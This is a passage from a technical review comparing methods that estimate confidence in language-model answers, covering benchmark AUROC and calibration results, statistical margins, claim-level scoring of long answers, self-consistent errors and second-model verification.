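| TopK, once | 0.746 | 0.210 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.765 | 0.208 |
| VPD, once | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| Degree score | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Single number, repeated | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| TopK, repeated | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| VPD, repeated | 0.825 | 0.086 |
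| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

Methods that only compare replies, such as semantic entropy and the degree score, all scored the same set of low-temperature answers, while VPD, DiNCo and SteerConf each selected their own answers to score. Average accuracy was about 70% either way, so this difference probably matters little for the averages, but it could affect a close comparison.

### How much of the difference is chance

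An AUROC from 500 questions is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on how many answers the rarer group has. Suppose there are n₁ correct answers and n₀ incorrect ones, and the AUROC is A. A common approximation for the standard error, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random correct answers both score above a random incorrect one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that a random correct answer scores above two random incorrect ones. The table applies the formula to four of the benchmark's combinations, using an AUROC of 0.80.

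| Model and dataset | Correct | Incorrect | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 240 | 260 | 0.020 | ±0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 130 | 370 | 0.025 | ±0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini, TriviaQA | 440 | 60 | 0.025 | ±0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 478 | 22 | 0.037 | ±0.07 |

GPT-5-mini got only about 22 CoQA questions wrong, so which method ranks first can depend on a handful of them. A gap between two methods on one combination of model and dataset has to reach roughly 0.04 to 0.07 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.07 to 0.10 for GPT-5-mini on CoQA. The lower figures apply when the two methods tend to misjudge the same answers, because part of the sampling error then cancels.

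The averages over 12 combinations are more precise. Their standard error would be about 0.007 if the combinations were independent, and up to twice that if each method tends to fail on the same questions across models. SteerConf, repeated VPD, repeated TopK and DiNCo are within 0.01 of one another, which is too close to rank them. Repeated VPD and SteerConf beat the degree score by about 0.04, which is probably a real difference. Repeated VPD beats it in 10 of the 12 combinations.

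The degree score's lead of 0.02 over semantic entropy would be doubtful on its own, but the degree score is ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations, and both were tested on the same answers. The formula also leaves out the error from the choice of judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that this choice could make a single AUROC vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04.

### What helps and what doesn't

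Asking for a stated confidence five times works better than asking once. When the model gave a single number, repetition raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations, by 0.09 on average. Much of this gain comes from agreement between the replies, since an answer that appears in only one reply gets little support. The stated numbers also seem to help, because repeated VPD beats methods that use agreement alone.

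With a single request, VPD does about as well as the eigenvalue score (0.771 against 0.776), which takes one request for the answer and five more for comparison. For ten thousand questions, VPD takes 50,000 fewer requests. The averages by model show where the extra requests help.

| Model | Degree score | VPD, once | VPD, repeated | SteerConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.798 | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
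| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.787 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.795 |

Each figure is an average over three datasets, with a standard error of about 0.015. Repeating VPD adds 0.06 to 0.08 for the first three models but nothing measurable for GPT-5-mini, where a single VPD request beats the degree score by 0.07. GPT-5-mini always reasons before it answers, so it may already have compared several candidates before writing down its probabilities, though a single model is weak evidence for this explanation. Wang and Zhang offer another reason for the weak degree score, that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways and so looks less consistent than it is.

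Extra replies also help some methods more than others. When Wang and Zhang varied the number of replies from Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rose with each increase for methods that compare replies, but fluctuated without a steady gain for repeated stated confidence.

#### NLI models and sentence vectors

Among methods that only compare replies, the best four were SelfCheckGPT, the degree score, kernel language entropy and SNNE (a smoothed version of semantic entropy that skips the grouping step), with AUROCs from 0.781 to 0.783. All four use an NLI model. Average similarity of sentence vectors reached 0.765, and SINdex, which uses sentence vectors to group replies by meaning, reached 0.771. Wang and Zhang attribute the difference to NLI models being more likely to detect when similar replies disagree on a date or a name.

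The advantage is small, and not every method that uses an NLI model has it. Semantic entropy uses one but scored slightly below both vector methods, perhaps because sorting replies into sets loses the partial agreement that the other four methods retain.

#### Debate and shared reasoning

Having several copies of a model discuss the answer takes many requests and did not reliably help. In Collab, five copies with different roles each give an answer and a confidence, and five more then discuss these answers. The final confidence is the average confidence of the copies that support the winning answer. Collab's AUROC of 0.787 is no better than SelfCheckGPT's, although Collab uses considerably more requests. Wang and Zhang suspect that copies with a minority answer switch to the majority answer even when it is wrong.

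ArgLLMs has the model write arguments for and against the answer, then rate the answer and each argument. For example, if the model rates the answer at 0.8, a supporting argument at 0.6 and an opposing one at 0.9, the opposing side is stronger by 0.3, so the method cuts the confidence by 30%, to 0.56. ArgLLMs had an AUROC of 0.721, the same as when the model states a single confidence number. Some of the arguments dealt with side issues, and any overconfidence in the ratings carries over to the final estimate.

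COTA, which compares the reasoning behind the replies by checking whether the steps in one chain entail those in another, did no better, with an AUROC of 0.698. Two sound chains of reasoning can reach the same answer with few steps in common, so the method penalises differences that don't affect the answer.

#### No method wins everywhere

SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA, while repeated VPD performed best overall on TriviaQA. By model, SteerConf led for the two Qwen models, repeated VPD for DeepSeek-V3.2, and repeated TopK for GPT-5-mini. Several of these leads are too small to be reliable. For example, GPT-5-mini's AUROC was 0.831 with repeated TopK and 0.817 with a single VPD request, a gap no larger than the standard error. SteerConf's lead of about 0.05 over the degree score with the Qwen models is more convincing.

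Question format also matters. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, semantic entropy fell to 0.692, below the 0.758 for a single stated number. T3, which has the model argue for each option before assigning probabilities, did best at 0.858. Free-text questions have no options to argue for, and a ranking of methods on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how well they work on free-text questions.

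### Calibration in the benchmark

The ECE column is harder to interpret than the AUROC column because many of the scores are not probabilities. Semantic entropy with five replies ranges from 0 to 1.61, so it has to be converted into a confidence, and there is more than one formula for doing so. If four of five replies agree, the entropy is 0.50. Dividing this by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.69, while e^(−entropy) gives 0.61. If such answers are right 65% of the time, the first confidence is too high and the second too low. Both formulas rank the questions identically, so the AUROC is the same.

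Wang and Zhang set aside the 50 tuning questions partly for such conversions, and advise treating the resulting ECEs as a secondary guide. Some conversions clearly worked badly. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the similarity of sentence vectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.759 but an ECE of 0.553. Using the model's accuracy on the 50 tuning questions as the estimate for every answer would have given a far lower ECE, because that accuracy would usually be within about 0.06 of the true rate.

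Always forecasting the model's accuracy on the dataset would give an average Brier score of about 0.16 over the 12 combinations. Repeated VPD (0.127), DiNCo (0.145) and SteerConf (0.153) did better than this constant forecast, and the degree score (0.157) was barely better. A single VPD request (0.169) and a single stated number (0.245) did worse, although both help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants probabilities from these methods should first fit a curve to labelled answers.

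Repetition can also make calibration worse. The table compares ECEs for the hardest and easiest cases in the benchmark.

| Prompt | Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, once | Repeated | GPT-5-mini on CoQA, once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.643 | 0.319 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| TopK | 0.590 | 0.300 | 0.024 | 0.169 |
| VPD | 0.198 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.188 |
| Hedging words | 0.644 | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.099 |

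Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence in a single reply averaged roughly 0.9. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence was close to that. Averaging over repeated queries lowers confidence in both cases, because any reply that disagrees pulls the average down. For example, if four of five replies give the same answer at 0.98 and the fifth counts as zero, the confidence is 0.78. This reduction improves calibration when a model is overconfident but worsens it when the model is already well calibrated.

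DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same effect on CoQA with every prompt except the one for hedging words. SteerConf, which prompts the model to be cautious, did worse than any of these prompts for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, with an ECE of 0.440. Labelled answers can correct this too, although an accurate model needs more of them because it makes few mistakes.

### What a user loses without internal access

A user choosing between a closed and an open model may want to know whether access to the model's internals would improve the estimates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divides the methods that need such access into two kinds. One uses token probabilities, and the other uses attention weights or hidden states (the vectors the model computes while processing text).

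Ou and colleagues tested methods with and without internal access on the same tasks. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for the probability of the whole answer and for the degree score, first when the model answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step.

| Model | Answer probability, direct | Degree score, direct | Answer probability, with reasoning | Degree score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
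| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.654 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.667 | 0.812 |

Token probabilities were clearly better in one case, when Qwen3-4B answered directly. For Llama 3.2 3B, also answering directly, AUROC was 0.597 with the answer's probability and 0.836 with the degree score. When the models reasoned first, the degree score was much better every time. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with reasoning, AUROC for Qwen3-4B was 0.664 with the answer's probability, 0.872 with the degree score, and 0.930 with BSDetector, which also needs only queries.

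A likely reason is that a long reply contains many tokens that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) supports this. Averaging the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, while averaging over everything the model wrote, including a longer explanation and formatting, gave 0.64. Token probabilities from an API would therefore be most useful to someone who could pick out the few tokens that state the answer.

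In Ou and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, adding token probabilities to repeated replies did not help. Semantic entropy weighted by those probabilities was never noticeably better than the degree score, which ignores them, and was sometimes worse. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, semantic entropy reached 0.862 and the degree score reached 0.882.

A model's hidden states may contain more information about whether its answer is correct than its output does. Alves and Vermeersch trained a logistic regression on the last hidden state of Gemma 2 2B to predict whether its answer was right. For users who can't access hidden states, they trained classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer. The hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best text classifiers and the answer's token probabilities both had 0.80. When the model was asked for a score along with its answer, the score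 predicted correctness about as well as guessing.

The design limits how far the 0.08 gap generalizes. The study used one small model, and 98.5% of its 10,705 test answers were to SQuAD questions, where the passage contains the answer. Alves and Vermeersch left out every method that repeats the question because of cost, so the test doesn't show how the hidden-state classifier compares with the best methods available to a user with query access. The other 164 answers were to TruthfulQA questions. On these, the hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70), and asking the model to judge its own answer gave 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73). This sample is too small to show which method is better. The classifier's advantage also shrank on datasets it had not been trained on.

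Other comparisons favour repeated queries. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on internal states. Janiak and colleagues found that, when a judge labelled the answers, semantic entropy also beat both perplexity and an internal-state score for Mistral. On this evidence, a user who can sample several replies per question loses little by having only query access, at least when the model reasons before it answers. The loss is larger for someone who can get only one reply per question and has thousands of labelled answers on which to train a hidden-state classifier.

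### Stronger models and harder questions

None of the four models in Wang and Zhang's benchmark was among the strongest available by late 2026, and two of the three free-text datasets are now easy. Agreement between replies may become less informative as models improve on such questions. On TriviaQA, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.837 for both Qwen models, which were right 48% and 73% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.719 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.740 for GPT-5-mini, which were both right almost 90% of the time. The AUROC of repeated VPD did not decline, and was 0.839 and 0.863 for these two stronger models.

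Ou and colleagues found an even weaker signal for DeepSeek-V3 when it answered TriviaQA questions directly. The degree score reached 0.573, and SelfCheckGPT, at 0.479, did no better than chance. A strong model gives the same reply to such questions nearly every time, so its remaining mistakes look as consistent as its correct answers.

The pattern doesn't hold on harder questions. On HotpotQA, where the four models' accuracy ranged from about 26% to 61%, the degree score did no worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.827) and GPT-5-mini (0.780) than for Qwen3-4B (0.780). Mbacke and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and found that agreement worked much better than stated confidence on the difficult questions of SimpleQA, and about as well on Natural Questions. The difficulty of the questions relative to the model seems to matter more than the model's overall strength.

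Some newer tests use much harder questions. *Probability is Not Enough* covers competition mathematics from the AIME and HMMT contests of 2024 to 2026, though with the same two small Qwen models. Each contest has only about 30 problems. If a model answered each problem once and got 20 right, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, which is too wide to separate any of the better methods in Wang and Zhang's table.

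The authorship test with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, leading models of late 2026, measured only stated confidence, so it can't show whether repeating the question or listing rival answers would have improved the ranking. Comparing these methods on familiar datasets will take many more than 500 questions. For a model that is right 95% of the time, reducing the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.02 takes about 1,500 questions. A harder dataset, on which the model makes more mistakes, would require fewer.

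## Evidence on summaries and other long answers

A summary is harder to label than a short answer, because two good summaries can share few words. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was pursued by the kitty". They describe the same event, but their ROUGE-L F1 score is 2 × 2/(5 + 7) = 0.33, so the second sentence would count as correct at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The false sentence "The cat chased the dog" scores 0.80 against the first.

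A summary can be partly true, which a single label of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) can't represent. If one of its five statements is wrong, either label is wrong about part of the summary, and neither identifies the error. Accuracy is also only one part of a summary's quality. The study by He and colleagues covers four: relevance (the summary has the important points and little else), consistency (it agrees with the document), coherence and fluency. A summary can be accurate and well written but leave out the document's main point.

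### One label per news summary

Pedapati and colleagues nevertheless gave each summary a single label, using the same ROUGE rule as for short answers. They tested their classifier, which learns from how replies change when the prompt changes, on Pegasus-large and BART-large summaries of articles from the validation sets of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The paper reports 4,000 articles but does not make clear whether that is per dataset or in total. The table compares the classifier with the seven scores that use no labels, including word overlap, which is the average ROUGE score between repeated summaries.

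| Model and dataset | AUROC, word overlap | AUROC, best of seven | AUROC, classifier | ECE, best of seven | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| BART, XSum | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The classifier ranks Pegasus summaries moderately well, though less well than most models' short answers. It ranks BART summaries barely better than chance and slightly worse than plain word overlap does.

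BART's classifier had an AUROC of 0.77 on Pegasus's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, as high as Pegasus's own classifier, so poor training isn't the main reason it does worse on BART's summaries. Pegasus's classifier also reached only 0.57 on BART's summaries. The variation in BART's summaries apparently has little to do with whether they resemble the reference.

The ECEs for BART are oddly high. Always predicting the average accuracy estimated from 1,000 labels would usually give an ECE of about 0.03 or less. Logistic regression also learns the average accuracy, so an ECE of 0.19 or 0.20 suggests a fault in the fitting or a difference between the training and test data.

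The AUARCs for Pegasus on CNN/Daily Mail are inconsistent with each other, as are those for Llama on SQuAD. Given its AUROC, the classifier's AUARC of 0.74 requires an accuracy of at least 46%, while eccentricity's 0.43 requires at most 42%. The paper also reports stated confidence for both models but doesn't explain how this was obtained from models built to rewrite text, not to answer questions about it.

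Counting semantic sets had an AUROC of 0.51 in all four cases. Two summaries rarely entail each other, because each usually has some detail that the other lacks. So nearly every summary forms its own set, and the count is the same for almost every article.

Pedapati and colleagues repeated the test with labels from GPT-4 instead of ROUGE. The classifier's AUROC rose to 0.81 and 0.79 for Pegasus, and to 0.64 and 0.61 for BART. Its ECE fell to between 0.05 and 0.16. Word overlap still matched or beat the classifier for BART, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.63. But they prompted GPT-4 only to rate how similar two summaries were, from 0 to 1. The labels therefore still measure similarity to one editor's summary, and a summary loses credit for including a true and important fact that the editor left out.

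Pegasus and BART both date from 2019 and are far smaller than current chat models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on summaries written by a 2026 model.

### How the quality measure changes the ranking

Two larger studies avoid the threshold by using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Like AUARC, it measures how quality improves as the user rejects the least confident outputs, but quality can be any number and not just 0 or 1. The result is then rescaled:

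PRR = (area for the method − area for random rejection) / (area for a perfect ranking − area for random rejection)

A random ranking has a PRR of 0 and a perfect one has a PRR of 1. A negative PRR means the method tends to reject the better outputs. The earlier five-answer example has a PRR of 0.74.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested uncertainty methods on XSum summaries by Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They scored each summary against the reference summary with ROUGE-L and AlignScore. Methods that compare repeated summaries did well with both measures, while most methods based on token probabilities did no better than chance. The exception was conditional PMI, which uses token probabilities to estimate how much the article contributes to the wording. It did far better than every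 other method with ROUGE-L, but not with AlignScore.

The same benchmark groups outputs by length, combining summaries with translations, mathematics and question answering. The table gives PRRs for four of the seven groups, using AlignScore or a similar measure of quality.

| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
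| Number of semantic sets | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Word overlap between replies | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Degree score, using contradiction | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Degree score, using entailment | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The degree score does much better with entailment than with contradiction for the longest outputs. Long replies can differ without contradicting each other, like the vague answers in Lin and colleagues' tests. But the groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so length may not be the only cause of these differences.

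He et al. compared 14 methods using 31 measures of quality. Only four of the methods work with query access, and the researchers tested these on summaries by GPT-3.5. The table gives PRRs on XSum for five of the measures. UniEval is a trained evaluator that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and SummaC compares the summary with the article sentence by sentence.

| Quality measure | Semantic sets | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Word overlap |
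|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| UniEval, consistency | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SummaC, consistency | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, consistency with the article | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, overall quality | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

ROUGE-L and the judge's overall score rank the four methods in opposite orders, but three of the methods are within 0.01 of one another on the judge's score. The disagreement between UniEval and SummaC about consistency matters more. Both are supposed to measure whether the summary is factually sound, yet word overlap ranks best on UniEval and worst on SummaC.

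None of the four methods beat random rejection on XSum when results were averaged over all the measures in this test. This may be partly because He and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit variation. If they also used this setting for the repeated summaries, the methods had almost no variation to measure.

When the judge saw both the article and the reference summary, the reference usually influenced the ranking of methods more than the article did. Someone who wants to measure faithfulness should therefore show the judge only the article.

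He and colleagues also used 100 summaries of dialogues in which people had marked seven kinds of error, such as outside information, faulty reasoning and opinions stated as facts. Word overlap had the highest average PRR over the seven kinds, at 0.21, while the other three methods averaged below 0. All four had positive PRRs for outside information, from 0.16 to 0.31. All 15 automatic quality measures they tested had negative average PRRs against the human annotations, including −0.26 for ROUGE-L. These figures are rough, because there were only 100 summaries and probably few examples of some errors, but they are a reason to doubt any ranking of methods based on one automatic measure.

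### Scoring each claim separately

A program can split a long answer into claims and estimate a confidence for each, rather than a single confidence for the whole answer. Suppose a user asks about the 1904 Summer Olympics and the model answers that St. Louis hosted the Games, that they were the first in the United States, and that about 2,000 athletes took part. The first two claims are true, but the third is false because only about 650 athletes competed.

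1. Ask the same question five more times, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary.
2. Have a language model split the original answer into claims that make sense on their own. "They were the first in the United States" becomes "The 1904 Summer Olympics were the first in the United States".
3. Use an NLI model to judge whether each of the five other answers entails each claim.
4. Give each claim the share of answers that support it, or the average probability of entailment.
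5. Show the scores beside the claims, combine them into one number, or remove the claims with low scores.

| Claim | Answers that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis hosted the Games | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| They were the first in the United States | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| About 2,000 athletes took part | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.67. If the scores were calibrated, this would be the expected share of true claims, and the probability that the whole answer is true would be at most 0.2, the lowest score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program keeps the first two claims and drops the false one.

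The second claim scores 0.8 because one answer doesn't mention it, though that omission isn't evidence that the claim is false. Using the probability of non-contradiction in step 3 would avoid this penalty but would also give a high score to an invented detail that no other answer mentions.

A good summary leaves out most of the document, so two good summaries can make different claims. But someone with a summary usually also has the document, and can check each claim against it without a reference summary or repeated replies. An NLI model may struggle with a long document, so a program can compare each claim with one passage at a time and keep the highest probability of entailment. This probability estimates whether the claim is faithful to the document, and a faithful claim can still be false if the document is wrong.

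### A comparison of claim-level methods

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score the parts of a long answer. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 other topics (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). Each model wrote one answer to each prompt to be judged and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claims and labelled each claim by checking it against the Wikipedia article on the topic.

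Besides checking whether the other answers entail a claim, the study tested two more elaborate methods for scoring claims. The graph method collects the claims from all the answers, merges duplicates, and links each claim to every answer that entails it. Claims that are central in this network get high scores. The question method, like Farquhar and colleagues' test on biographies, turns each claim into a question and measures how well repeated answers to it agree. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model.

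| Unit and method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, entailment by other answers | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Claim, graph | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| Claim, questions | 0.635 | 0.572 |
| Sentence, entailment by other answers | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| Sentence, closest sentence in each other answer | 0.645 | 0.615 |
| Sentence, questions | 0.670 | 0.586 |

Simple entailment works as well as the graph method, which has to split all eleven answers into claims rather than just one answer. The graph method also has more variants, so picking the best one for each model slightly overstates its performance. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim worked better than the question method but worse than simple entailment and the graph method.

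Claims are easier to judge than sentences because one false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. In biographies written by GPT-4o mini, 65% of the claims were correct but only 35% of the sentences were.

The question method often fails because it is hard to turn a small claim into a good question. Bouchard and colleagues use the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model asked for her profession might answer "comedian" once and "writer" the next time. Both are true, but the method treats the difference as a sign of error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with questions, possibly because their claims were larger and combined several facts.

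Answers had about 25 claims on average, so comparing each claim with ten other answers takes about 250 runs of the NLI model. Using more than five other answers brought almost no further gain, and using only five would halve the number of runs.

Few of the methods were well calibrated. Most had an expected calibration error above 0.1 for claims, and three of the graph variants were above 0.6, so the scores need calibrating on labelled claims.

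Removing doubtful claims made the answers more accurate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%, but also removed over a third of the correct content. Out of 100 claims, this would remove about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving 50, of which about 45 are true.

Splitting an answer into claims helps less when only one score is needed for the whole answer. For GPT-4o's biographies, the claims' average entailment score correlated at 0.56 with the share of correct claims, compared with 0.55 for BERTScore between complete answers. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.59. Using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

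### Questioning the model about its own claims

Checking whether a model's other answers entail a claim can fail when the model makes an early mistake and builds on it. For example, a model that mistakes a politician for a painter may invent exhibitions and a style. Several biographies may share the mistake and so support each other. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) found in *IUQ* that a model could write such biographies and still give inconsistent answers when asked for the person's profession in a separate conversation.

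Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, adds a check of this kind to the entailment score. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each one several times without seeing the original text. It then estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. A high percentage lowers confidence in the claim and, to a lesser extent, in the claims that follow.

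For example, suppose 60% of the answers contradict the first claim, that the person was a painter, and none contradict the next two. If the penalty halves with each claim, the three penalties are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. The claim about exhibitions therefore gets a lower confidence score even if every other biography repeats it. The paper's formula multiplies this penalty by the entailment score, which can't be right as printed because it gives zero uncertainty to a claim that no other answer supports.

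Fan and colleagues asked six models about 50 people and 50 other topics, and collected five long answers for each. GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia. The table gives AUROCs, first for GPT-4o's own answers and then averaged over the six models.

| Method | GPT-4o, people | GPT-4o, topics | Average, people | Average, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by other answers | 0.732 | 0.705 | 0.833 | 0.723 |
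| Graph method | 0.749 | 0.722 | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Interrogative method | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The interrogative method performed best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its average lead over simple entailment was 0.03 for people and 0.02 for topics. Many claims come from the same few people and topics, so a small lead for a single model could be chance, but the consistency across models suggests a real gain. Most of the gain comes from the questions themselves. In a test with four of the models, passing the penalty on to later claims raised the average AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.856 for people and from 0.733 to 0.738 for topics.

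Questions helped here, although they did badly on their own in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. They may have helped because this method checks whether the answers contradict the claim, rather than whether they agree with each other. For example, the answers "comedian" and "writer" differ, but neither contradicts the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor.

The extra check takes a lot of computation. For GPT-4o, 485 long answers produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers, or about 126 short answers for each long one. The whole procedure used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. Fan and colleagues' results exclude every reply in which the model declined to answer.

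Both claim-level studies tested facts that the models recalled from memory, not summaries of a document. To use the interrogative method on a summary, the user would have to include the document with every question, because the model may be unable to answer without it. A summary with five claims could require 45 requests, each containing the full document, whereas checking the claims directly against the document takes one pass through it.

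## Errors that these estimates miss

### The mistake a model repeats every time

Chicago was the original choice to host the 1904 Summer Olympics, so it is a plausible wrong answer. Suppose a model gives it in all five replies. The table compares the agreement scores for these replies with the scores for two sets in which the most common answer is right.

| Score | Chicago five times | St. Louis five times | St. Louis three times, Chicago twice |
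|---|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Degree uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eigenvalue score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Degree confidence in the most common answer | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

If confidence is measured by how often the model repeats an answer, a mistake it makes every time gets full confidence, more than a right answer it gives three times out of five. BSDetector does only a little better. If the five further replies are identical to the answer, its confidence can't fall below 0.7, even if the model twice calls its own answer incorrect.

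Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most current methods amount to clustering a model's replies, and so measure internal consistency rather than correctness. Labelled answers can correct the confidence estimates only on average. In the earlier example of 300 labelled answers, the fitted curve gives all 120 unanimous answers a confidence of 0.88, although 14 of them are wrong.

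Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that they repeat when resampled. For each question, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if an NLI model judged all 16 to have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

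A model upgrade can therefore raise accuracy but make agreement a weaker signal. In the 300-answer example, 14 of the 95 errors (15%) are unanimous. A better model that avoided 60 of the other 81 errors would make 35 errors in total, and the same 14 (40%) would be unanimous.

Some errors stop being unanimous when more replies are sampled, because a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time has only a 4% chance of appearing in all fifteen replies. More replies don't help with an error that the model makes practically every time.

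When every sampled reply to a question has the same meaning, the share of answers that are wrong varies widely. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Qwen3-8B, 44% of such answers were wrong on a Chinese version of SimpleQA and 25% on TriviaQA. For the larger ERNIE-21B, the figures were 23% and 14%. The paper's remedy uses the model's raw token scores, which a user with query access can't see.

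Tan and colleagues also compared how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

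The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of 0, a correct answer can at best tie with an error, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers whose samples all agree. The third row shows that the model's judgement of its own answer is still somewhat useful where agreement is not, which is a reason to collect both. Tan and colleagues measured this judgement by the probability of the token for "true", so a user with only query access would have to ask the model for a number instead.

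In held-out data, these errors are the wrong answers on which all samples agree. An AUROC for the whole dataset can hide them, so the user should separately report the number of unanimous answers and their accuracy. Finding no errors in 60 unanimous answers shows only that their error rate is probably below 5%. Agreement is the same for every answer in this group, so its AUROC there is 0.5, and it is worth computing the AUROC of every other score within the group.

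### Asking a second model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Llama may have got some of the other questions wrong too, but its replies to those would usually have differed from Qwen's.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a better formula could predict errors more accurately from one model's replies. They trained a neural network on labelled answers to predict errors from the full matrix of similarities between replies. The best existing scores came close to matching the network, so new formulas would probably add little. Adding a second model's replies clearly improved the network's predictions, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

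Their procedure calls the second model, the verifier, only for doubtful cases:

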